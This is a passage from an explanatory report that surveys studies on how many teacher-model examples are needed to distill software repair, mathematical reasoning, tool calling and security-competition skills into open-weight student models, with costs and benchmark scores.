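Between 400 and 16,000 runs, each doubling added about 2.5 points, and the gain per doubling did not clearly shrink. The low figure at 3,000 and the high one at 4,200 are probably noise. The three students trained on 4,200 runs scored 39.0%, 40.6% and 45.8%, although they differed only in random seed. Across all their experiments, Shen and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points between such repeats. They advise caution about any difference below two or three points, so a single doubling is about the smallest step their method can detect.

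The gain per run shrinks quickly, because every doubling takes twice as many runs as the one before. The first 400 runs added nine points, or one point for every 44 runs. Between 7,400 and 16,000 runs, each point took about 3,300 runs.

R2E-Gym's results fit this pattern. A student trained on 400 runs scored about 28%. It was almost certainly the largest student, since the next size down reached only 26.8% with the full set. Another 2,900 runs raised the score to 34.4%, a gain of about 2.2 points per doubling of the number of runs. The 14-billion-parameter student stopped improving at around 800 runs, so more data can stop helping a small model early. Shen and colleagues saw a similar limit in an 8-billion-parameter student, which scored 31.7% whether it learned from GLM-4.5-Air or from the much stronger GLM-4.6.

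Fu and colleagues also report steady gains for each doubling, with no sign of levelling off, in students of 32 and 72 billion parameters. However, their curves plot scores against training steps and end at roughly 500 steps, which is about five passes over 13,000 runs in batches of 128. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeated passes over the same runs. When they added runs from another collection of tasks, SWE-rebench, the 72-billion-parameter student rose from 66.0% to 68.0% in SWE-agent, but the 32-billion-parameter student fell from 62.4% to 61.4%.

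### Catching up with the teacher

Before training, Shen and colleagues' student was 26 points behind its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. About 400 runs closed a third of that gap, 1,000 closed half and 16,000 closed 85%. If each doubling kept adding 2.5 points, the student would need roughly 50,000 runs to match its teacher. The team's fitted curve gives a cost of $19,000, or about 100,000 runs at 18.7 cents each. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the data. The curve also levels off at about 70%, far above the teacher's 50.5%, although the team expects a student to gain little once it has matched its teacher.

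A stronger teacher helps only with large sets of runs. GLM-4.6 scores ten points higher than GLM-4.5-Air, but students trained on 16,000 runs from each scored 47.1% and 46.6%. With 25,000 runs from GLM-4.6, the student reached 49.5%, still 11 points behind that teacher. A developer who only wants a moderately good student can therefore use a weaker teacher and lose little.

Students came closest to their teacher on a narrower target. The team trained a student on 8,000 runs from Django, a web framework that supplies 231 of the 500 benchmark problems. The student solved 52.2% of the Django problems, compared with 51.2% for the teacher and 45.6% for a student trained on 10,000 general runs. This test is larger than the one in SWE-smith, which used 22 SymPy problems, and its result also supports the premise that a narrower skill needs less data.

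The student's match with its teacher is weaker than it looks. The team trained on several versions of the Django data and reported the one that did best on the benchmark. The student trained on unfiltered Django data solved 49.9%. On SymPy, the unfiltered student solved 46.7%, less than the student trained on general runs (48.9%). With a context of 64,000 tokens, the teacher was ahead by 2 to 13 points on Django, SymPy and a third project, Sphinx. Specialising on Django clearly saved data, but the student trained on 8,000 runs matched its teacher only under the tighter context limit.

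Training on software runs can also improve other skills. Fu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student rose from 58.0% to 66.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 61.4% to 90.5% on a test of writing short programs, while its score on a broad test of knowledge stayed at 83.6%. The student started as a pretrained model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so almost any sensible fine-tuning might have produced some of these gains.

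### Three ways to need fewer runs

One approach is to shorten the runs. Han and colleagues had the teachers propose several possible actions at each step, such as inspecting a file or editing it. A program with access to the bug's location and the relevant tests picked the most useful one. A second pass then deleted steps that the repair did not need. After training on these runs, the 30-billion-parameter student scored 59.2%, compared with 56.4% after training on ordinary successful runs, and the 4-billion-parameter student scored 37.8%, compared with 33.6%. Both students also used about a tenth fewer steps and 21% to 29% fewer tokens on the benchmark.

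The larger student's gain of about three points is close to the noise that Shen and colleagues measured. This method makes each kept run more valuable, but it does not reduce the number of requests, because the teacher has to generate several candidates for each step that is kept.

Shortening the runs can also remove what the student needs. Shen and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning from 4,200 runs and left only the commands, and the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below that of the untrained model. In R2E-Gym, removing the teacher's thoughts lowered the score by four points. Providers of closed models often hide the full reasoning. This may explain why Shen and colleagues' student reached 30.0% with about 4,800 checked runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 38.5% with about as many by GLM-4.5-Air, although the two teachers score about the same on the benchmark. At 2.5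 points per doubling, that difference equals the gain from about ten times as much data.

The second way is to choose harder tasks. Fu and colleagues found that tasks made from real pull requests are sometimes impossible or trivial. In one, the issue specifies a full commit hash, but the tests check for its first seven characters. In another, the issue names the file and the exact text to change. They had GLM-4.7 attempt every task four times and kept successful runs only from tasks it solved once or twice. They also discarded runs that used a command that could download the finished fix.

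Collecting 13,000 runs this way took at least 181,000 attempts, of which about 7% were kept. Sampling and sorting the runs cost $576,000, or about $44 per kept run, on top of the $891,000 already spent building the tasks. The student trained on these runs scored 12 points higher in SWE-agent than one trained on runs from SWE-rebench tasks, but the team applied the once-or-twice rule to both sets of runs, so the comparison does not test the rule. SWE-smith's experiment with easy and hard tasks showed no clear benefit.

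Zhao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, with the same teacher, student and scaffold throughout. The student reached 54.8% after training on runs from SWE-Gym's tasks, 54.6% with SWE-smith's tasks and 64.0% with the researchers' own. Their tasks take more turns to solve, but they also come from many more projects and gave the student more runs. SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks could have supplied about 12,000 runs at most. Any of these differences could explain the nine-point gap.

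The third way is to start with a better student. Before training on any runs, Qwen 3 solves 24.4% of the problems at a context of 32,000 tokens, more than the SWE-Gym student solved in another scaffold after training on 491 runs. A developer can also choose a model that has already learned to write software. Qwen3-Coder has the same size and design as Zhao and colleagues' student and scores 51.6% as released, while the general-purpose version starts at 22.0%. A developer can therefore get most of the improvement that the 71,498 runs produced by downloading Qwen3-Coder for free.

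Older data may do little for a newer student model. Shen and colleagues trained two generations of Qwen on SWE-smith's runs and tested both at 32,000 tokens. The older model scored 32.6%, while the newer one scored only about 25%, barely above its starting score. They conclude that SWE-smith's method suited the older model specifically. The newer model may also have gained little from those runs because it could already work as an agent.

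### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

A developer whose tasks come with tests can train a student without any teacher output, using reinforcement learning in which the tests score the student's attempts. Two projects from 2025, DeepSWE and SkyRL-Agent, did this with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3. DeepSWE reached 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and SkyRL-Agent 39.4%.

Training without a teacher costs more than distillation. Shen and colleagues calculate that training DeepSWE took 9,180 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, or about $18,360, and training SkyRL-Agent took 4,601 hours, or about $9,202. On their curve, distillation reaches SkyRL-Agent's score for $352, or about 1,900 runs. A developer with no access to a teacher would therefore pay about 26 times as much to reach that score, though still less than $10,000.

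Reinforcement learning works badly when the student is too weak to solve many tasks, because nearly all its attempts fail and it learns almost nothing from the test results. It also needs a system that can safely run thousands of attempts during training. But the starting models are now much better. Han and colleagues list one student that started from Qwen3-Coder and reached 62.0% through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues' student achieved a score close to that in another scaffold with 71,498 teacher runs.

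Reinforcement learning can also follow distillation. When the reward came only from tests, Han and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter student rose from 59.2% to 61.1%, but their 4-billion-parameter student fell from 37.8% to 36.2%. When a separate model also graded how well the students had worked, they reached 63.5% and 38.9%. MiniMax 2.5 wrote the criteria that the grading model learned from. The better version therefore still depended on another model's grades, much as Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude's.

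## Mathematics from about a thousand worked solutions

In software repair, the student learned far more from the first few hundred runs than from the same number added later. Two experiments in early 2025 had a similar result in mathematics, with about 1,000 examples each. Their teachers were mostly reasoning models, which write out thousands of tokens of working, check it and try other approaches before they answer.

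Both experiments fine-tuned the same student, the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, and tested it on AIME 2024, 30 problems from a US secondary-school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so differences of a few points mean little.

### s1: 1,000 solutions by Gemini

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources for *s1* (2025). More than half were mathematics problems from websites, and the others came from sources including old AIME papers, science olympiads and Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered every question, and the team kept its reasoning and answers.

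They then removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. They also dropped every question that the student or a smaller Qwen model could already solve, which left 24,496. From these, they repeatedly picked a field at random and drew one question from it, favoring those with long reasoning, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 fields.

Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at the $2 an hour used for DeepSWE's training cost earlier. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for its teacher. It also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. The AIME score rose further to 56.7%, without more training, when the program added the word "Wait" where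 the student would have stopped reasoning, which made it continue.

The 1,000 examples contain about 5 million tokens, based on the average length of 5,058 tokens given in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025). But Gemini answered all 59,029 questions, so the project made 59 requests for every example it used. At the same average length, the full pool would contain about 300 million tokens, though the true figure is probably lower because the selection favoured long answers. Those 59,029 requests are about 40% of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

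A developer could probably manage with far fewer requests to Gemini. Only the preference for long reasoning required the teacher's answers, since the team judged difficulty with two open-weight models. However, they did not test a set of questions chosen before any request to Gemini. The choice of questions clearly matters. A student trained on 1,000 examples picked at random scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, and one trained on examples spread evenly across fields, without regard to difficulty, scored 26.7%, no better than before training.

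### LIMO: 817 examples from a pool of millions

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) selected problems even more strictly. It began with tens of millions and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. It then kept only problems that DeepSeek-R1 and other strong reasoning models often got wrong, and sampled 817 of these to cover different areas of mathematics.

The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including DeepSeek-R1, so LIMO is only partly distillation. The team discarded wrong answers and chose solutions that explained the hard steps fully and included checks of their results along the way. The paper does not give the number of model requests, which was probably far more than 817, because strong models had to attempt many candidate problems several times. It describes the training method but not how long training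 took. The set has about 5.8 million tokens, slightly more than the s1 set, so each pass over it would take about as long on the same chips.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on 817 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| MATH500 | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA | 48.0% | 66.7% |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 49.9% | 72.8% |

The two teams' results can't be ranked against each other because the teams scored the model differently. On the same 30 AIME problems, the same model before fine-tuning got 26.7% when Muennighoff and colleagues took its single most likely answer, and 16.5% when Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts.

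A side experiment in *LIMO* makes the amount of teacher output easier to count. Ye and colleagues trained the student only on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 500 problems from past AIME contests. It scored 51.5% on AIME 2024 and 91.2% on MATH500. A student trained on solutions to 500 easy problems scored about 16 points lower on AIME. If DeepSeek-R1 answered each question once, the better student's training data took only 500 requests, though the past contest problems closely resembled the test.

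### Why so few examples were enough

Both teams explain these results in the same way. Muennighoff and colleagues argue that pretraining on trillions of tokens exposes a model to a great deal of reasoning, so the ability is already there and fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues hypothesize more generally that the number of examples a model needs depends on how much relevant knowledge it already has and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, rather than on the difficulty of the task itself.

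Several results fit this explanation. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 set were correct by the team's own grading. The student probably learned little new mathematics from them, but a wrong solution can still show how to work through a problem at length. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *OpenThoughts* that removing doubtful answers from a much larger set did not improve the student.

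The length of the solutions also mattered. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades of quality and trained a student on each grade. Students trained on the two lowest grades wrote answers averaging 230 and 445 tokens, while those trained on the top three averaged about 5,000. The student trained on the best grade outscored the one trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH500.

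Repeated attempts did not make up for the untrained student's shorter reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues had it answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still scored below the trained student.

LIMO's student also improved on material unlike its training examples, which were all mathematics problems, none in Chinese. Its score on a Chinese-language mathematics contest rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, and its science score also rose, as the table above shows. The 817 problems cannot have taught it much physics or chemistry, so it probably learned a way of working that it could apply to knowledge it already had.

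### The same examples with a weaker student

If this explanation is right, the same examples should help a student model much less if it has learned less mathematics. Ye and colleagues tested this with Qwen1.5, an older model with the same architecture and number of parameters, but with less and poorer mathematics and code in its pretraining data. After training on the 817 examples, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500. Qwen-2.5 had scored 79.4% on MATH500 before training on them.

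The comparison leaves some doubt. Ye and colleagues report no score for Qwen1.5 before training, so the size of its gain is unknown. They also did not train it on 100,000 examples, which would have shown whether more data can make up for missing knowledge. Qwen-2.5 came out later in 2024, so its pretraining data was more likely to include the AIME 2024 problems, which could explain part of its lead on that test.

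Comparing students of different sizes supports the same conclusion. The company Bespoke Labs released about 17,000 examples with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on them scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, according to figures collected by Muennighoff and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the same examples scored 14.3%, according to Guha and colleagues, while their untrained model of that size scored 15.0%. These scores come from different tests, but the 49-point gap between the students is much larger than the differences between test methods seen so far.

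### Sets of a million examples and more

Guha and colleagues wanted to make the best possible 7-billion-parameter student. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, answers and teachers, and then built a set of 1.2 million examples, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.0% to 69.0%. On AIME 2025, which the team did not use while designing the set, it rose from 8.0% to 53.3%.

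Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the student scored 46.3% before this training. In a smaller experiment, training on 31,600 mathematics examples by QwQ-32B raised this to 71.6%, and the full set of 1.2 million raised it to 84.2%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from less than 3% of the data. The remaining third took roughly 40 times as much data, with a gain of about 2.4 points for each doubling.

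The team also found that 16 answers to each question worked about as well as one answer to each of 16 times as many questions, so a developer who runs out of good problems can get more training data by having the teacher answer each one several times. With 31,600 examples, a student trained on QwQ-32B's answers scored seven points higher in mathematics than one trained on DeepSeek-R1's, although DeepSeek-R1 itself does better than QwQ-32B on several benchmarks.

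A still larger set came from an Nvidia team that won a competition for solving national-level olympiad problems. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) took 540,000 problems from an online mathematics forum and had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write 5.2 million solutions. They kept the 3.2 million (62%) that reached the expected answer. For problems with no known answer, they treated the most common answer as correct. They also trained their students on 1.7 million solutions that run computer code and 566,000 examples of choosing the best of several solutions. At LIMO's average length of about 7,100 tokens, the 5.2 million solutions alone would total 37 billion tokens, more than 6,000 times the size of the LIMO set.

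Moshkov and colleagues compared their student models with those DeepSeek had released, which learned from about 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives each student's average score on AIME 2024 without code or voting.

| Student's parameters | DeepSeek's students | Nvidia's students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26.8% | 61.6% | 34.8 |
| 7 billion | 54.4% | 74.8% | 20.4 |
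| 14 billion | 65.8% | 76.3% | 10.5 |
| 32 billion | 66.9% | 76.5% | 9.6 |

The smallest student gained most from the larger set. With millions of examples, a 7-billion-parameter student came within two points of one more than four times its size, and both were close to their teachers, which scored 78.1% and 79.1%. The training also differed in other ways. DeepSeek's set covered other subjects, and Nvidia's students of up to 14 billion parameters had a second round of training on harder problems. The pattern still fits the teams' explanation, since a small model has less knowledge to draw out and more to learn.

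The evidence conflicts on whether larger students also benefit from large sets. When Ye and colleagues trained their student on 114,000 examples from an earlier OpenThoughts release, it averaged 58.3% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for LIMO. With 100,000 ordinary solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, it averaged only 32.3%, well below its score before training. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained their student on all 59,000 of their examples, it scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, only 3.3 points more than with the 1,000 they selected, and the training took 394 chip-hours. The test has so few problems that the margin of error on that difference runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20, so the larger set could still bring a substantial benefit.

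A thousand well-chosen examples can apparently teach a large student most of what it could learn from a good teacher, but two other results suggest that more examples would teach it more. In the s1 comparison, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, compared with 50.0% for the s1 student without the "Wait" trick. DeepSeek's student had a stronger teacher and 800 times as many examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match it. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), students of 7 and 8 billion parameters kept improving as the training set grew, with no sign of levelling off at 500,000 examples. A 70-billion-parameter student also improved with more than 1,000 examples on all four tests.

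Moshkov and colleagues found another use for a small training set. They wanted solutions that combined reasoning with computer code, but DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B kept to their usual format whatever the instructions. The LIMO model followed them, which the team attributes to how little reasoning training it had received. They had it write 1.2 million solutions and kept 15,000. After training on these, QwQ-32B produced 260,000 usable solutions, and a further round led to the final 1.7 million. A developer could therefore start with a few hundred examples and generate the rest on its own machines. The method worked much better than the self-training in SWE-Gym, perhaps because the team filtered heavily and used a stronger model in the second round.

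### What a small number of examples measures

Training Qwen-2.5 on 817 examples produces a model that solves hard contest problems, but most of the work that made this possible happened during pretraining, which Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, paid for before releasing the model for free. The number of examples therefore reflects how far this particular student was from the skill, and Qwen1.5 was clearly much further away. It is of little use for estimating what it would cost to create the skill from nothing, or how much data another skill would need.

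This weakens mathematics as evidence for the first premise, that a narrow skill needs far less generated data than broad capability does. Neither experiment compared a narrow set with a broad one. The s1 examples came from 50 fields, and LIMO's mathematics examples also improved its student in science. The students learned something closer to a general habit of reasoning at length, which took little data to teach because they already had nearly everything else they needed.

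That habit did not extend to every kind of work. Guha and colleagues' student was trained on 1.2 million mathematics, programming and science examples, none of which were agent runs. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), it averaged 0.6% on a group of agent benchmarks, while the 7-billion-parameter student from SWE-smith averaged 3.0%. *LIMI* (2025) claims strong results in agent work from only 78 examples, but its student, GLM-4.5, was already a capable agent.

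A few hundred requests can be enough to teach an open-weight model a skill it almost has. If the skill depends on knowledge the student lacks, the developer would need a better student or far more data. Developers therefore have to estimate the number of examples for each skill and each student, and that number can change when a new open-weight model comes out. Some models already have the habit that s1 taught. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has a reasoning mode even in its 1.2-billion-parameter version. Another thousand solutions of the s1 kind would probably add little to a student like that.

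## Tool calling as one skill or many

The mathematics experiments mostly tested students on new problems of a familiar kind. With tool calling, researchers can also test a student on tools it has never used, which helps to show how narrow the copied skill is. Anthropic says tool calling was one of the skills the Chinese laboratories wanted from Claude.

To let a model use tools, a developer gives it a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. If a user asks for today's weather in Palo Alto, the model writes a call such as `get_weather("Palo Alto", "today")`. The scaffold runs the function, and the model then answers the user or makes another call. The model has to pick the right function or recognise that none will help, fill in the arguments, read the result and decide whether to go on. Software agents do the same with little more than a command line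 and a file editor.

### Generating and checking the examples

In *APIGen*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,673 working functions in 21 categories, such as education and sports. Most were web services, and 134 were Python functions. They showed a teacher model one or more of the functions with a few sample questions and answers, and had it write a new user request and the call that would satisfy it.

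A tool call is easier to check than most model output because a program can run it. The first check removed badly formatted examples and calls to functions that did not exist. The second ran each call and removed the ones that failed. In the third, another language model compared the result with the request and rejected mismatches, such as when the user had asked for two things and the call fetched only one.

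Four open-weight teachers each wrote about 40,000 examples. The share that passed all three checks ranged from 34% for the weakest teacher to 84% for DeepSeek-V2. The team released about 60,000 examples from the two best teachers, 75% of what those two wrote. If each request produced one example, writing the released set took about 80,000 requests, and the third check took another 69,000.

The team fine-tuned a student of about 7 billion parameters and tested it on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which had 2,000 test cases at the time. The student scored 85.7%, compared with 40.4% before fine-tuning and 82.9% for GPT-4o. A student of 1.3 billion parameters scored 74.4%. Putting the rejected examples back into the training set lowered both students' scores, and the smaller student's score fell more.

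In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a newer student with 8 billion parameters gained much less from the same APIGen data. Its score on BFCL's simple Python functions rose from 50.0% to 61.5%, but it reached 78.3% when trained on another collection, ToolACE. On a harder test set from the same study, the APIGen-trained student scored 48.8%.

Each APIGen example is a single request and the calls that answer it, but agents usually have to work through several steps. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) recorded longer runs with tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Of about 2,800 servers, it kept the 495 that worked and needed no account, which offered more than 2,000 tools.

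Five open-weight models wrote the tasks, and one of them, Kimi-K2, rated the tasks for difficulty and realism. Three teachers (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B) then attempted the tasks with the real tools. A program discarded runs that had failed tool calls or made no calls, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the rest on whether they completed the task without wasted steps. The team also added conversations with follow-up questions, and requests that none of the available tools could serve, to teach the student when not to make a call.

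The full collection has 1.53 million runs. The team trained its students on 119,300 of the best-rated ones, twice as many examples as APIGen used, but the gains on a later version of BFCL were far smaller. The 32-billion-parameter student rose from 61.7% to 70.5% and the 7-billion-parameter one from 55.1% to 58.3%. These students could already handle single requests. The larger one gained at most three points on those, but its score on multi-turn conversations rose from 26.4% to 46.5%.

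Xu and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter student on only the single-request part of the data. Its BFCL score rose by 2.5 points, but it got worse at τ-Bench, which tests how well a model serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Its score on the shop tasks fell from 44.5% to 37.0%. Adding the other kinds of task to the training set raised that score to 48.5%, and the longer conversations helped most. Making one correct call and handling a whole conversation therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and training on examples of the first can harm the second.

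### Pooling agent data from several domains

If tool calling were one skill, training on runs from one kind of agent work should help with the others. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 existing collections of agent runs, including those of SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, so it needed no new runs from a teacher. The collections all used different formats, so every run was converted into a common sequence of actions and observations, then into the format of each scaffold.

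The pool has 1.3 million runs. More than a million come from one synthetic collection, and the team used only one in a thousand of those. They trained the command-line agents on about 30,000 examples and the web-browsing agents on about 20,000 different ones. The table shows scores before and after training for students based on Qwen-2.5. These students use the version tuned for code on every benchmark except GAIA.

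| Benchmark | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (SWE-agent) | 0.4% → 20.2% | 2.0% → 34.4% | 2.2% → 40.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (OpenHands) | 2.8% → 20.4% | 5.8% → 30.6% | 10.6% → 36.8% |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | 4.5% → 21.0% | 5.5% → 22.2% | 10.9% → 22.9% |
| AgentBench OS, operating-system tasks | 3.5% → 27.1% | 2.8% → 20.8% | 27.8% → 34.7% |
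| GAIA, general assistant tasks | 7.3% → 9.1% | – | – |

Larger student models learned much more about software repair than smaller ones from the same data, but all three sizes scored within two points of each other on website tasks.

Training on the whole pool instead of specialised data alone helped the smaller students but not the largest. The largest student scored 40.3% on software repair, almost exactly what Yang and colleagues got from SWE-smith's 5,016 runs alone, so the other 25,000 or so examples did not improve its score. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 20.2%, compared with 15.2% for SWE-smith alone. Song and colleagues also repeated the SWE-smith runs until that set was as large as the pool. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 11.0% with the repeated runs and 16.6% with the pool.

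The team attributes the gain to the variety of the pool. But at its sampling rates, the pool also contained about 2,700 software-repair runs from another collection and three copies of SWE-Gym's 491 runs. These extra repair runs alone could explain the gain. To avoid interference, the team also trained the coding agents without web-browsing data and the browsing agents without coding data, so the study does not test whether either kind of work helps the other.

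Related data can also be of little use. The same 8-billion-parameter model solved 0.2% of the repair problems after training on two collections of short programming exercises. On GAIA, a student trained on a single general collection, AgentInstruct, scored 0.6%, down from 7.3% before training.

*Terminal-Universe* (2026) tested transfer between domains more directly. It reports that training a 27-billion-parameter student on about 10,300 runs from software projects raised its score on a benchmark of command-line tasks from 47.0% to 50.0%. The gain is small for so many runs, especially since both kinds of work use the command line.

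The other study, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), used no software tasks. The model practised on 363 tasks with documents, calendars and browsers, and most of the tasks took dozens of tool calls. A program graded the results, so the method was closer to reinforcement learning than to distillation. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), reports that the same model gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 9.6 on Toolathlon, an outside test of tool use. These figures come from a single training run, but they suggest that office work and programming share the skill of keeping track of a long task.

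### Familiar and unfamiliar tools

A stricter way to test whether the skill is narrow is to give the student tools that were absent from its training. As *Toolcompass* (2026) defines this condition, no tool appears in both training and testing, and the agent first sees a description of the test tools when it has to use them.

The opposite case is a fixed set of tools. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) tests a 270-million-parameter model, small enough to run on a phone, on 15 categories of phone action. Training on a small synthetic dataset covering those categories raised its accuracy from 29.3% to 76.5%, and it picked the right function in every category. A version that Google had already tuned on a different set of phone actions scored 17.2% on the 15 categories, worse than the model without that tuning. Learning one set of actions apparently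 made a model this small worse at a related set.

*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on unfamiliar tools. It combines ten public datasets, including Toucan, with 2,937 new examples generated by Qwen3-32B, giving 390,060 examples and 22,606 tools in total. The student was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Each test question came with 20 tools to choose from, including some that closely resembled the right ones. The table shows how often the student named exactly the right tools.

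| Training examples | Questions needing one call | Questions needing several calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 22.7% |
| 979 | – | 57.1% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 21.0% |
| 20,000, with no tools from the test | 89.8% | 22.4% |
| 390,060 | 92.9% | 80.7% |

On questions that need one call, the student scored less than four points lower with unfamiliar tools than with familiar ones. It had apparently learned to read a description and match it to a request, which works for any tool with a decent description. This part of tool calling looks like a single general skill, and the student learned it about as well from 20,000 examples as from 390,060.

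Results on questions that need several calls are harder to interpret. Training on 979 examples produced about 60% of the improvement from the full set. Training on 979 examples of single calls still raised the score to 51.9%, so much of the gain may have come from learning the format. Neither student trained on 20,000 examples improved, but Liang and colleagues warn against comparing those runs with the full one. It remains unclear whether planning several calls carries over to unfamiliar tools.

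A correct call also needs the right arguments. After training on the full set, the student chose the right tool for 92.9% of the single-call questions but got the tool and every argument exactly right for only 27.1%, up from 19.8%. A looser comparison of the arguments gave 48.6%. Some of the failures are probably differences in wording, but the student clearly improved less at filling in arguments than at choosing tools.

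A student that must use unfamiliar tools benefits more from varied training examples than from a larger number of them. *DIVE* (2026) compares students trained on 12,000 examples from one to four domains. Scores on outside benchmarks rose with the number of domains. Adding more examples from the same domain mainly helped with familiar tools, and as the training sets grew, single-domain training fell further behind more varied training on most outside benchmarks.

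The benefit of variety also shrinks eventually. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of practice environments, each with its own tools, grew from none to 1,978, but the gains slowed after about 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better scores on multi-turn tool use than competing methods with 85 environments and 2,575 tasks, far fewer than those methods used. Both results depend on the environments as well as the number of examples, and EnvFactory's students were also trained with reinforcement learning.

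None of these studies measured how many more examples a student needs to handle unfamiliar tools as well as familiar ones. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025) recommends training directly on the tools the student will use, if the developer knows them, because this worked significantly better than relying on the student to generalise.

For estimating data, a domain is narrow when the training examples resemble the situations the student will face. The number of tools is a poor measure of this. A software agent can work with only two tools, but every project it opens is different, and the students in the repair experiments needed thousands of runs to come near their teachers. A phone assistant with 15 kinds of action receives each request in many wordings, but a small dataset can cover most of what it has to do.

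## Security-competition agents: Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo

An agent that looks for security flaws works much like one that repairs software. Five researchers at Amazon Web Services and Monash University ran two experiments on this skill in 2025, Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo. Both fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 3 and evaluated them on the same tests. Cyber-Zero trained on 9,464 runs and CTF-Dojo on 486, yet their largest students scored within two points of each other.

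### How the tests work

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver gets some files or the address of a server and looks for a hidden string called the flag. This may require exploiting a flaw in a running program, breaking a weak cipher, or working out what a program does without its source code. Scoring only requires comparing the submitted string with the correct one.

Both experiments used three collections of past challenges. InterCode-CTF comes from a competition for secondary-school students, NYU CTF Bench from a university competition, and Cybench from four professional ones. The researchers left out 17 challenges that needed images or no longer worked, leaving 323. The student had up to 40 turns for each. The reported average pools all 323 challenges, so the 192 university ones count almost five times as much as the 40 professional ones.

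### Cyber-Zero: runs without a computer to run on

Competition organisers usually switch off their servers when the contest ends, so there is often nothing left for a teacher model to practise on. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced runs without a working system by using the write-ups that many contestants publish to explain how they solved a challenge. One copy of the teacher, DeepSeek-V3, played the contestant, while another played the computer and invented a plausible reply to each command. Only the second copy could see the write-up, and it could give a short hint when the contestant got stuck.

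The researchers collected 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges and generated three runs from each write-up, 18,564 in all. They kept a run only if the contestant found the flag and the record passed several checks of format and content. They also dropped runs longer than 32,768 tokens to save compute. About half of the runs survived, compared with 8% in SWE-Gym, but the teacher had help here.

The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter student, with the teacher's own scores on the same tests.

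| Benchmark | Challenges | Before training | After 9,464 runs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, secondary school | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench, university | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Cybench, professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| All | 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% | 30.3% |

The student went from solving about 71 challenges to solving 108, or 33.4%. Of those 108, 75 were secondary-school challenges, 60 of which the untrained model could already solve. The student solved most of the secondary-school challenges, but only 26 of 192 at university level and 7 of 40 at professional level.

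Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024, scored 37.2%, solving 12 more challenges than the student. The paper says the student matches Claude, but "approaches" would be fairer. At the lowest public prices, the tokens for the student's solved challenges cost $0.59, against $22.16 for Claude's.

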